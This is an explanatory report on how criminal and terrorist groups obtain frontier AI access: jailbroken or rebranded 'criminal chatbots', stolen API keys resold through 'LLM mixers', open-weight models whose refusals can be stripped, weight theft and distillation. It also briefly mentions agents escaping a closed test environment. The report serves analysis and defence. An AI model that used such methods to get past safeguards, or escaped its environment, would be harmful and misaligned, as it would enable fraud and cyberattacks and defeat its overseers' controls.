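# How criminal and terrorist groups obtain powerful AI, and why access to it is hard to control

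## The routes to a powerful model, and the terms needed to follow them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to AI models that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time. The same abilities help people commit fraud, break into computer networks and possibly make weapons, so the companies try to deny some people access and to stop everyone else from using the models for harm.

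Almost no criminal or terrorist group can afford to build a powerful AI model of its own. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A group that wants a powerful model therefore has to obtain access to one that someone else has made. The route it takes determines what it gets and whether anyone can later take it away.

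### Using a model, holding it, and holding it without safeguards

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units. What it has learned is stored in the strengths of the connections between them, which are numbers called the model's weights. During training, software adjusts the weights to correct the model's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples, using tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training is very expensive, but the finished weights are saved in a file that costs little to copy, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model or train it further.

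Most customers never handle that file. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud company's. Customers send text to the model and get text back through a chat website or an API, a connection that lets other programs use the model. A program using the API sends an API key, a secret string of characters that the developer uses to identify which account to charge. Anyone who has the key can use the model at the account owner's expense until somebody cancels the key. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the file for anyone to download.

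Malware, software written to damage or spy on a victim's machine, shows how much the difference matters. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a survey of the market at the end of 2025 by the security firm Trend Micro, Ciancaglini and Sancho describe malware that gets new code from a commercial model while it runs. When the model's provider notices and revokes the API key, every copy of the malware loses that function at once. Researchers at New York University built an experimental program that avoids this problem by downloading a whole model to each infected machine, where no provider can revoke it. But the download is 11 gigabytes, and Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt that one that large would go unnoticed for long.

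A model's safeguards are partly in its weights and partly on the developer's servers. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and that training is part of the weights. On their servers, they filter requests and answers, monitor for suspicious accounts, and ban users. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, which are weak protection by themselves. People with access to the weights can often reverse the refusals easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The developer also cannot repair the safeguards or withdraw the model once copies are in circulation.

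The same model weights can be offered with very different safeguards. Anthropic releases one set of weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair also mentions a "helpful-only" version, which exists during training and has no safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same two-name arrangement for the next release.

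Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so the difference between them must be in the software around the model. A thief using a stolen Fable login would still face the safeguards in that software, while one who copied the weights would avoid them. If the copied weights were those of the helpful-only version, the thief would also have no refusals to remove.

### What counts as a dangerous capability

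Much criminal use of AI is mundane, such as writing scripts for call-centre fraud. The case for restricting frontier models rests mainly on dangerous capabilities, a narrower set of abilities that would let users do severe harm they could not otherwise do, or could do only much more slowly. Developers set thresholds for these capabilities in advance and test each new model against them.

The clearest current example comes from cybersecurity. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level the company calls Critical. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human intervention, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only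 a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra in terms close to the first condition. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, and nobody has to direct it along the way. OpenAI still released it to the public, with strengthened safeguards. The safety of that release depends on those safeguards, so a route around them matters much more for Astra than it did for the chatbots of 2023.

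Judgements about AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems did not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous one in the real world. Two months later, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. Some of its tests use simulated company networks, one of which requires a chain of 32 steps across about twenty machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about twenty hours. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good score does not show that a model could get through a well-guarded network.

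A model's biological abilities are harder to judge because a realistic experiment on weapons could break national security laws or treaties, so researchers often test models on harmless stand-ins. Anthropic uses two thresholds. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2.

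Its successor also stayed below CB-2, though its test results were higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which teams worked on set scenarios with the model's help. In a scenario involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within sixteen hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work unaided would have taken fifteen working days, against 8.4 for an earlier model's trial. Yet no team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents as they appear, agrees with the rating but doubts that this kind of trial would give advance warning of a model that does reach CB-2.

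Even a model above CB-1 supplies only knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and difficult laboratory procedures still hinder novices. A cyber attacker faces far fewer such obstacles, since the model can write the attack and the target is already online.

### Who wants access

The groups that might want such abilities differ widely in money and knowledge. Someone new to crime has little of either and needs a product that works without modification. Bengio and colleagues found underground sellers offering ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment), and judged that some attackers would probably not have acted without AI. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of cybercrime, describes online forums as the main point of entry into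 cybercrime, where beginners find tutorials and established criminals recruit and vet them.

Organised crime has money, staff and equipment. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians who, according to Europol, ran about 1,200 devices holding 40,000 active SIM cards and rented out the phone numbers. Customers used the numbers to open more than 49 million online accounts. Asking new users for a phone number will not stop a group that can rent numbers this way. But wealth has not made these networks skilled at AI. Fraud centres now use voice bots to screen victims before a person takes over the call, but criminals often depend on public models that they have jailbroken, meaning they have found an input that gets past the model's safeguards.

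State-backed hackers have resources and patience. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a group with suspected ties to China used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Ciancaglini and Sancho warn against drawing broad conclusions about crime from this case. A group with state funding and a few chosen targets can put more effort into each attack than an ordinary thief, who takes whatever victim comes along. But state-backed and criminal hacking overlap. Europol finds that state-linked groups buy ransomware attacks and other disruption from criminals, who treat them like any other customer.

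Terrorist groups are hard to place on a scale of money and skill. They want the harm itself, so they might pay for an ability that no profit-seeking criminal would invest in, and they might need it to work only once. How much a frontier model would help them depends on whether AI mostly makes existing experts more efficient or turns novices into capable attackers, a question Bengio and colleagues leave open. If it mostly helps experts, the danger comes chiefly from states and the few groups that can recruit trained people. CB-1 is written around the novice case, a person with basic training and a known weapon. Terrorism also overlaps somewhat with ordinary cybercrime. Europol describes an online network called The Com in which hacking and extortion mix with child abuse, murder and violent extremism.

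### How the underground trade works

The dark web consists of sites reachable only through anonymising software such as Tor. A market there looks much like any shopping platform. A vendor posts a listing, the buyer pays in cryptocurrency, and the market holds the money in escrow until the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived. Vendors earn ratings and higher status levels over time. Buyers and vendors do not know each other's names and cannot go to court, so they rely on escrow and reputation instead of contract law.

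The weak point is the administrator, who holds everyone's money. In an exit scam, the administrator closes the site and keeps the money. *Bridging Divides, Transcending Borders*, another Trend Micro survey, by Hilt and Fuentes, describes how the people behind a market called Incognito went further in March 2024. They announced that users' messages had never been encrypted and threatened to publish 557,000 orders unless users paid. The fee rose with the vendor's reputation, from 100 dollars at level 1 to as much as 20,000 dollars at level 5. Police arrested the administrators two months later.

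Markets now close sooner because of police pressure, and Europol finds that many administrators plan their disappearance in advance. Police closed the drug market Archetyp in June 2025, and two of the largest remaining markets shut down soon afterwards. A new one opened in July and had almost 64,000 listings by the end of November. Buyers move easily to new sites, but no site lasts long enough to earn much trust. Because investigators can trace many cryptocurrency transactions, criminals now favour "mixing" services, which pool many people's funds to hide where each payment came from, and coins designed to resist tracing.

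Much of the trade that matters for AI has left dark-web markets or was never there. Hilt and Fuentes found that English-language dark-web markets deal mainly in drugs. Sellers of stolen accounts charge about the same on ordinary sites, so they gain little from the extra trouble of using Tor. Remote logins to hacked computers were a staple of the markets in 2015, but by 2024 that trade had largely moved to forums, and many sellers had opened their own shops. Advertisements that once gave full descriptions and prices now often send buyers to a channel on the messaging app Telegram.

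In 2024, AI still made up only 2.4 per cent of what Hilt and Fuentes counted on offer in the English-language underground, while access to hacked systems made up about half. Neither they nor Europol give a figure for how the AI trade divides between dark-web sites, forums and Telegram. Europol still regards the dark web as an important hub for malicious language models, but it also finds that the line between dark and ordinary sites is fading, with some forums running on both. Buyers who move to private channels usually lose the market's escrow and vendor ratings. A familiar name is a poor substitute for these protections, because many unrelated sellers trade under the WormGPT brand.

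### The five routes

A group denied access to a frontier model can try to get around the restriction in five main ways, which differ greatly in what the group ends up with.

| Route | What the buyer holds | Do safeguards remain? | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal chatbot, a service advertised as free of restrictions | Use of a model through the seller | In part: the seller gets round refusals, but a commercial model underneath still has its provider's monitoring | The provider of the underlying model; the seller; police |
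| Stolen access: another person's account, API key or server | Use of the model at the victim's expense | Usually all those that applied to the victim | The victim; the developer or cloud company |
| Open-weight download | The weights, for good | Only trained refusals, which the holder can remove | The developer before release; nobody afterwards |
| Stolen weights of a closed model | The weights, for as long as the thief keeps a copy | Only trained refusals, if that version had any | The developer before the theft; afterwards only someone who finds every copy |
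| Distillation, training one model on a stronger one's answers | The weights of a new model with some of the stronger one's abilities | Only what the copier chooses to build in | The developer while the copying goes on; nobody afterwards |

Criminal chatbots are easier to shut down than their advertising suggests. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no sign of home-grown models running on criminals' own machines, and most of the services were jailbroken commercial models. A model's provider can therefore shut a service down if it detects the traffic, even without knowing who runs it.

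Distillation is the least intuitive of the five routes because it doesn't require the original model's weights. The copier collects many answers from a strong model, the "teacher", and trains a weaker "student" to imitate them. This does not advance the frontier, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it can spread advanced abilities even from closed models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has filters for distillation attempts as well as cyberattacks, because the company wants to prevent near-frontier abilities from spreading without safeguards. When a filter is triggered, a different model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified.

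One route can also lead to another. A distiller who needs a great many answers also needs many accounts, and can use stolen ones. If the distiller then publishes the student's weights, the student becomes an open-weight model that groups unable to do the distillation themselves can download.

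## Criminal chatbots: what is sold and what the buyer gets

A criminal chatbot is usually somebody else's model under a new name. The seller adds a shop and a wrapper, which is a program that passes messages between the customer and the model.

The seller picks a model, either a commercial one reached through an API or an open-weight one running on a rented server. A wrapper sends each customer request to the model along with hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, and returns the answer. If the model is commercial, those instructions contain a jailbreak. An open model that no longer refuses anything doesn't need one, so the instructions may do little more than give it a name and a menacing manner. The seller puts the service online, advertises it on forums with screenshots of its output, and takes payment in cryptocurrency.

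The model's provider sees only the seller's account, so the customer gains some anonymity. But the seller's software handles every request and could keep a copy, and the customer cannot check whether it does.

Criminal chatbots can be built and sold using ordinary commercial services. XXXGPT, a 2023 service, ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that anyone could pay to use. Its seller put a demonstration copy on Poe, a public platform for custom chatbots, and took orders through a commercial web-shop service that accepts cryptocurrency. Lin, Liao and colleagues (*Malla*, 2024) monitored the demonstration copy from July 2023 to March 2024, and it stayed up the whole time even though it broke Poe's rules.

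On Telegram, bots take orders, answer customers' questions and track deliveries. Cynthia Kaiser of the anti-ransomware firm Halcyon called these bots "unmanned storefronts" at a security conference in June 2026 (Muncaster, 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*). Sellers often run a bot, a website and a forum thread at the same time, so they can keep selling if one is shut down.

### The first measurements

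Lin and colleagues, computer scientists at Indiana University, were the first to study this trade systematically. They searched nine underground markets and forums using 145 phrases related to language models, and collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of these advertised a criminal chatbot. Those listings covered 14 services from 11 vendors, and one vendor had posted 11 of the 25.

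The team also found 198 free chatbots on Poe and a similar platform, FlowGPT, that would write malware, phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) or fake websites. Of these, 174 ran on GPT-3.5. Those on FlowGPT had an average usage count of about 10,600, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots there. Paid services therefore competed with free ones from the start.

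Prices ran from 78 cents for 50 messages to $199 for a month. That was cheap by underground standards, since a ready-made worm (malware that spreads by itself) cost $399 on one forum. The researchers bought seven working services and obtained free copies of two others. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took their money and sent nothing. The seller of a fourth, DarkBERT, grew suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them.

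To identify the model behind each service, the team read the source code where they had it and otherwise monitored the service's network traffic. For three services that were still in doubt, they trained a classifier on 15,114 answers from six candidate models, and it picked the right model about 87 per cent of the time. They then tested all nine services with 31 requests taken from the sellers' advertisements, sending each request three times. The table gives the share of requests for malicious code that produced code that compiled, meaning that a computer could at least turn it into a runnable program.

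| Service | Price in 2023 | What was underneath | Code that compiled | State in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 (inferred) | 67% | Website gone |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI's Davinci-003 (inferred) | 65% | Dead: OpenAI retired the model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | Dead: OpenAI retired the model |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | 52% | Dead: OpenAI retired the model |
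| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | 29% | Working |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | Website gone |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | An "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 (inferred) | 21% | Working |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | 11% | Working |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | Working |

Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and performed worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10. Quality also had little to do with how long a service lasted. The four services that produced the most usable code had all stopped working by March 2024. Three of them stopped because OpenAI had retired two old models for all its customers that January. The four services still working scored 29 per cent or less for usable code.

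Counting advertisements overestimates what a buyer can get in this market, because the advertisements lasted much longer than the products. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up, although five of the nine tested services no longer worked. Three months later, the shops of WormGPT and BLACKHATGPT were still open, even though both had taken the researchers' money and delivered nothing.

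Code that compiles may still do nothing useful. When the researchers asked for programs to attack two known flaws in a call-centre system, they got 50, of which 22 compiled and none worked. More than a third of those 22 only printed a description of the flaw. Seven programs, from XXXGPT and BadGPT, did succeed against a training system built to be vulnerable. In a test of the chatbots' phishing emails, 83 participants recognised 78 per cent as phishing, against 69 per cent of phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 came out. Most of the chatbots' emails urgently demanded account details or money, which made people suspicious.

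These scores are for models from 2023, and a seller can now use a far stronger model without improving the wrapper. The findings on how the services are built and sold are much less outdated.

The study's best-known figure is WormGPT's income of $28,325, the total of 84 payments that Lin and colleagues traced to its two cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That total is probably too high. They value 0.2414 bitcoin at $26,783, which implies about $111,000 per coin, roughly four times bitcoin's price that summer. At the prices of the time, all the coins they list would have been worth something like $11,000. WormGPT's advertised price of €109 a month fits the lower figure better, since 84 such payments come to about €9,200, though some customers may have bought longer plans. Even $28,325 is a small income for a product that received so much attention, and some customers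 paid and got nothing.

### WormGPT's successors

The original WormGPT reportedly used GPT-J, a small open model. WormGPT's creator claimed to have trained the model further on malware and phishing templates. He soon closed the service, blaming the publicity. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) dates the closure to August 2023, but payments to WormGPT's addresses continued until 12 September.

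Sellers still use the name, but Rapid7, a security firm, finds that current versions share no code with the original and are often simple interfaces to models such as Grok or Mixtral. According to CSO Online (2026), some sellers using the name take payment without providing any service. Ciancaglini and Sancho found one group using it to look for investors, and are suspicious of the group's claim to have raised more than $3 million from 147 people.

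One of these successors does work. Researchers at Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, tested a service they call WormGPT 4, which began advertising in September 2025. They asked it to lock all the PDF files on a Windows computer, and it produced a rudimentary but working script, along with a ransom note giving the victim 72 hours to pay. Its operators will not disclose which model they use. A subscription cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life. The lifetime price was less than five months' fees, which suggests that the sellers did not expect customers to stay long or the service to last long.

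Unit 42 also tested KawaiiGPT, which is free and took less than five minutes to set up. KawaiiGPT wrote a phishing email and simple scripts for moving between machines on a network and for stealing saved emails. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that it relies on commercial models, including DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2, although its author presents it as a custom-built model.

Unit 42's article calls such tools "a new baseline for digital risk". But Andy Piazza, who works for the group, said that much of the malware the tools write is still detectable and less advanced than code from some recent AI-assisted campaigns, according to Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts*. He was more worried that beginners no longer need to know the technical vocabulary. Someone who has never heard of "lateral movement" can ask how to find other computers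 on a network and get a script that does it.

### Products that differ from their advertisements

Xanthorox, at $300 a month, was one of the more expensive subscriptions. Its seller advertised a custom model on private servers, which would have kept customers' requests away from any AI company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that Xanthorox ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini, connected by free open-source tools. Google then disabled the accounts and projects it had identified.

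Xanthorox customers may have got a better model than the one advertised. Ciancaglini and Sancho judge that none of the uncensored models a seller could run privately was as powerful as a fine-tuned Gemini. But the customers' requests went to Google, and the lack of privacy could matter more to someone planning a crime than the quality of the answers.

The clearest evidence about one of these businesses came in December 2026 from the leaked source code of a service, studied by analysts at Positive Technologies, a Russian security firm, and ITMO University. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), an article in the Russian daily Kommersant about ordinary models sold as "hacker AI", reports their findings without naming the service. More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid. The service used an open model from the French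 company Mistral, with a system prompt telling it to play an AI without restrictions. The sellers advertised automatic scanning of networks for openings and viruses that rewrite themselves to avoid detection, but neither function existed. In practice the model summarised public articles about cybersecurity.

Leaked code is better evidence than most other evidence about this market because it showed analysts what the service could not do. An outside test shows only how the service answered the questions testers thought to ask.

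For DIG AI, only outside tests exist. The security firm Resecurity found it in September 2025 as a free service on Tor that required no account. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) describes the firm's tests, which covered explosives, drugs and fraud. The chatbot answered the questions and wrote malicious scripts, though some heavier jobs took three to five minutes, which suggests that its owner had little computing power. Resecurity judged the output good enough for real crimes and warned that extremists could use it, but this is the firm's opinion, not a measured success rate. The owner says the service is based on "ChatGPT Turbo". If so, a terrorist asking about explosives gets at most what an ordinary commercial model could provide with its refusals suppressed.

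### How large the market is

Halcyon reported the sharpest increase. Its researchers examined 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets, and found that posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools rose 39-fold in two months, from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026. Resecurity found that mentions and use of malicious AI tools on criminal forums rose by just over 200 per cent over the whole of 2024 and 2025.

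However, Halcyon counted posts, and a single seller with a bot can publish hundreds. Its categories also include voice and video deepfakes, AI call centres and stolen accounts for ordinary chatbots. Kaiser said jailbroken and stolen services made up most of what was on offer. The increase is therefore weak evidence of how many criminal chatbots exist, and weaker evidence of how many people buy them. Ciancaglini and Sancho saw fewer new brands at the end of 2025 than before, and a market settling around a few lasting sellers.

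The few available customer numbers are small. The leaked service had about 200 paying users. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, but anyone can follow it without buying. KawaiiGPT's author reported just over 500 registered users. Nobody has comparable figures for the whole market.

Apart from the Indiana study, nearly all these numbers come from companies that sell protection against cybercrime and benefit when the threat looks large, which is a reason to be careful with their totals. But some of the findings that most make the threat look smaller also come from such companies. Positive Technologies and Rapid7 both describe a trade full of repackaged public models.

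### Why buyers get cheated

In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a lemon will pay only what an average car is worth. That is too little for the owners of the best cars, so they stop selling. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

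Criminal chatbots fit this description well. In a hypothetical market of ten sellers, each has the same number of customers, and buyers cannot tell the sellers apart before paying.

| Kind of service | Sellers | Worth to a buyer each month | Cost of serving a buyer each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4 | $100 | $60 |
| Basic | 3 | $50 | $30 |
| Scam | 3 | $0 | about $0 |

With four good services worth $100 each, three basic ones worth $50 each and three worthless scams, the average service is worth $55. Buyers who know this will pay no more than $55. A good service costs $60 to provide, because its owner has to pay for a strong model and keep replacing banned accounts, so the four good sellers withdraw. The remaining six services are worth $25 on average. A basic service costs $30 to provide, so the basic sellers withdraw too, and only the scams remain. No good services are sold, even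 though buyers would have paid $70 or $80 for one and its seller would have made a profit.

The real market has not collapsed this far. New buyers keep arriving without knowing how bad the average service is, and Lin and colleagues did find some services that worked. They found no link between price and quality, as one would expect if buyers cannot judge what they are buying, but nine services are too few to confirm this.

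In 2009, Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio applied Akerlof's idea to crime in "Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver". They looked at chat rooms where people offered stolen card numbers and bank logins for a small fraction of the money these supposedly gave access to. A thief who could easily empty an account worth $2,000 would not sell the login for $20. Either the money was hard to get out or the seller was a "ripper", who takes payment and delivers nothing. Rippers act like a tax on every honest deal. Herley and Florêncio concluded that competent criminals avoid this tax by dealing with people they already know, which leaves the open market to cheats and newcomers. They also warned against estimating criminal income from advertisements.

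Sellers' grander claims about criminal AI are doubtful for the same reason. Another security firm, Trellix, reports in *Weaponized AI* (2026) that a service called MessiahGPT costs from $8 a month. Its seller says the model was trained from scratch without any ethical limits, which Trellix could not verify. Almost no criminal group could afford to train a leading model, so the seller has either trained a much weaker one or not trained one at all.

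But a low price is weaker evidence of a bad product for software than for stolen bank logins. A thief can empty a stolen account only once, while the owner of a good hacking tool can use it and also rent it to a hundred other people. The owner still has some reason to keep a very good tool private, because every customer competes for the same victims and makes it more likely that a provider or the police will notice.

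### Whether reputation and free trials help

Akerlof pointed to remedies such as guarantees and brand names, and underground sellers have their own versions. MessiahGPT offers 50 free queries, and a service using the old DarkGPT name offers three. Forums have reviews, arbitrators who settle disputes, and guarantors who vouch for a deal.

In the invented market above, a free trial that exposed the three scams would save the market. The remaining seven services would be worth about $79 on average, so the good sellers could stay. But a scammer can connect the trial to a free open model. Suppose the convenience is worth $5 a month to a buyer. The average across all ten sellers is then $56.50, still below the $60 that a good service costs. The good sellers leave, the average falls to $27.50, and the basic sellers leave too. Buyers end up with a repackaged free model, which is very close to what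 Positive Technologies found in the leaked code.

Trials have other limits. XXXGPT offered one in 2023, yet it produced the worst code of the nine services tested. A beginner may be unable to tell whether a script works, and a Xanthorox customer could not have learned from a trial where the requests were going. A trial also can't show how long a service will last, which depends largely on the company whose model it runs on.

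Reviews give buyers some information about quality. Four of the services in the Indiana study had steadily positive feedback, and three of them (DarkGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT) were among the four best at writing code. But the listing pages carried no scam reports. Complaints about WormGPT, FraudGPT and others appeared in separate discussions that a buyer would have had to look for.

The evidence from 2026 is similarly mixed. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two sellers of AI access who were new to the forums and quickly collected endorsements from other users, which makes such endorsements weak evidence that a seller is reliable. On another forum, the administrator, who is responsible for trust on the site, advertised a tool for hiding malware in almost the same words as a public post on X from the day before.

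Reputation seems to work best where buyers can check the product themselves. Trellix followed a seller of "crypters", programs that disguise malware so that antivirus software misses it. The seller reportedly turned away jobs that would not meet the advertised standard. A customer can scan a disguised file with antivirus software and know within minutes whether the disguise worked, but a chatbot's advice on breaking into a company is much harder to check.

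Tools that act on their own, called agents, could change this, because it is clear whether an agent got into its target. In 2026 a seller on a forum advertised APEX AI, which supposedly takes the name of a target's website and returns a complete plan of attack, ending with ransomware. The buyer runs it on their own machine, so there is no account for an AI company to ban. Potential customers replied within a day. Trellix could not establish whether the tool works consistently.

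A possibly related seller, ApexDev, charges $100 a month for a tool with the same name. Its advertising is unusually frank, describing the tool as ordinary artificial intelligence and warning off anyone who expects finished malware from a single request. As a demonstration, ApexDev released a program that exploits a flaw in the file-compression tool WinRAR and said the AI had written it. Other hackers had been exploiting that flaw since 2025, so the program doesn't show that the AI can find new flaws. Sophos's researchers found good reviews of ApexDev, as well as several complaints in forum arbitration, all apparently resolved. Most sellers of criminal AI have a worse record, but nobody independent has tested ApexDev's product.

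There is little sign so far that purchased agents are being used in real attacks. As of February 2026, Google's researchers had seen an advertisement for autonomous criminal agents but no evidence that anyone was using them. Positive Technologies and ITMO later reviewed 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks and found autonomous or nearly autonomous action in five. Those five include lawful searches for flaws and tests in which agents escaped from a closed environment, so fewer than five were crimes.

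Good criminal AI may also be sold without an advertised monthly price. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a developer who builds AI systems to order for $1,500 to more than $8,000, and Rapid7 reports that professional-grade systems cost thousands. At these prices, the buyer can discuss the work with the builder and not return if it fails. This looks like the private upper level of the market that Herley and Florêncio described, which outsiders see least.

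Most experienced criminals don't seem to want a branded chatbot. ReliaQuest, a security firm, found forum users recommending uncensored open models they could run themselves, jailbreaks for mainstream models, and genuine accounts bought from other criminals. When one user asked why nobody had built a capable AI hacker, others blamed unreliable answers and costs that few criminals could afford. Sellers of criminal chatbots are left with customers who can't judge quality, which gives the sellers even less reason to improve their products.

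## Stolen accounts and keys: the resale of access to leading models

The genuine accounts that ReliaQuest saw forum users recommending come from a separate trade. LLMjacking means using someone else's account, key or server to run AI models at the owner's expense. The security firm Sysdig coined the term in 2024, basing it on cryptojacking, in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. A buyer of stolen access can get a leading model for a small fraction of what its developer charges.

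A stolen login to a chat service gives the thief one person's subscription. A stolen API key is more useful, because software can send thousands of requests with it while the owner's bill grows. A business's account with a cloud company such as Amazon or Google can be even more useful. These companies sell computing power and access to many developers' models, so a thief who controls the account can create new keys or switch on AI services. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports several break-ins in which the victim had never used those services. Some companies also leave their own AI servers open to the internet, so thieves can use them without a login.

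Sugue's article draws on *The Rise of LLMJacking*, a Google Threat Intelligence Group report dated 2 November 2026. The report is based on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and most of the figures for losses in 2026 come from those cases.

### From a leaked key to a paying customer

Programmers often write a key into a program so it can reach a model, then publish the code by mistake. Thieves get other keys and logins through phishing, badly configured servers and earlier break-ins. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes a group that ran a fake sign-up page for a club of AI users. The page tricked people into handing over the token that proved they were already logged in, so the group didn't need their passwords or the codes on their phones.

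Heaton (2026) explains in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* that deleting a leaked key from published code does not disable it, because copies survive in older versions of the code and with anyone who has already taken it. Heaton also describes a case from Microsoft in which a criminal's AI agent began searching public code for secrets and five minutes later was taking data out of the victim's store of keys.

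Researchers at Stony Brook University measured how quickly thieves find a leaked key. According to Heaton, they hid working keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic inside 300 decoy software packages, which they put on eight public sites without advertising them. A bot tried one of the Amazon keys 7.86 seconds after it appeared. Thieves took much longer to spend the credit on the AI companies' keys. The OpenAI keys went unused for weeks before somebody spent the balance in less than 24 hours. The researchers think that thieves checked the keys and sold them, and that a buyer kept them until they were needed.

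A smaller test found thieves looking for AI access in particular. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr (2026), describes decoy servers that handed out fake Amazon keys. Over six days, one operator took 53 keys and tried each on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, within ten seconds of taking it. The operator always requested the cheapest model, which would show whether a key could reach AI services while adding almost nothing to the bill.

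Both tests used keys left where bots were likely to look. They show how fast thieves find an exposed key, but not how often companies expose one.

Often one group steals the access and another sells it to the public. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some groups break in and others run what Google calls "LLM mixers". A mixer is a server that holds many stolen keys. Customers send their requests to the mixer, which uses one of the keys to forward each request to an AI company and then passes back the answer. Customers never handle a stolen key, and they may not notice when one stops working, because the mixer can switch to another.

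### How the trade grew

In May 2024 Sysdig described intruders who got into cloud accounts through a known flaw in Laravel, a popular toolkit for building websites, and looked for access to Anthropic's Claude models. GBHackers (2024) reported that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Sysdig soon raised its estimate. CyberInsider reports that attacks using Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most capable models, cost over $100,000 a day, and that attackers sent more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock on 11 July 2024. By then attackers had also begun to switch on models that their victims had not enabled.

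Google's figures for 2026 are charges that victims actually faced, whereas the 2024 estimates were mainly of what a thief could run up if nobody noticed. The Hacker News quotes Google as saying that some incidents led to more than $100,000 of fraudulent charges in a single day, and that totals at some organisations reached up to $1 million before anyone cut off the access. The victims were in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, and included financial, retail, technology and transport companies. In one case, Sugue reports, the thieves made more than 500,000 calls to a model in under eight hours, or about 17 a second.

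*LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), an article for Sysdig, describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which emerged between those two dates, as the first such campaign with a clear marketplace and an identified operator. Automated scanners looked for unprotected AI servers, the operation tested what each one could do, and a shop resold the access through Telegram and Discord for PayPal and cryptocurrency payments. Pillar Security, the firm that named the campaign, counted about 35,000 attack sessions and found access on sale at 40 to 60 per cent below list price. Each session was an attempt, so thieves presumably used far fewer servers.

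Later in 2026 the best discounts were far larger. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the *Financial Times* that underground markets were selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97 per cent off. The top ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, according to 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, a Chinese report of the interview, so a $200 subscription would cost $6 a month at that discount.

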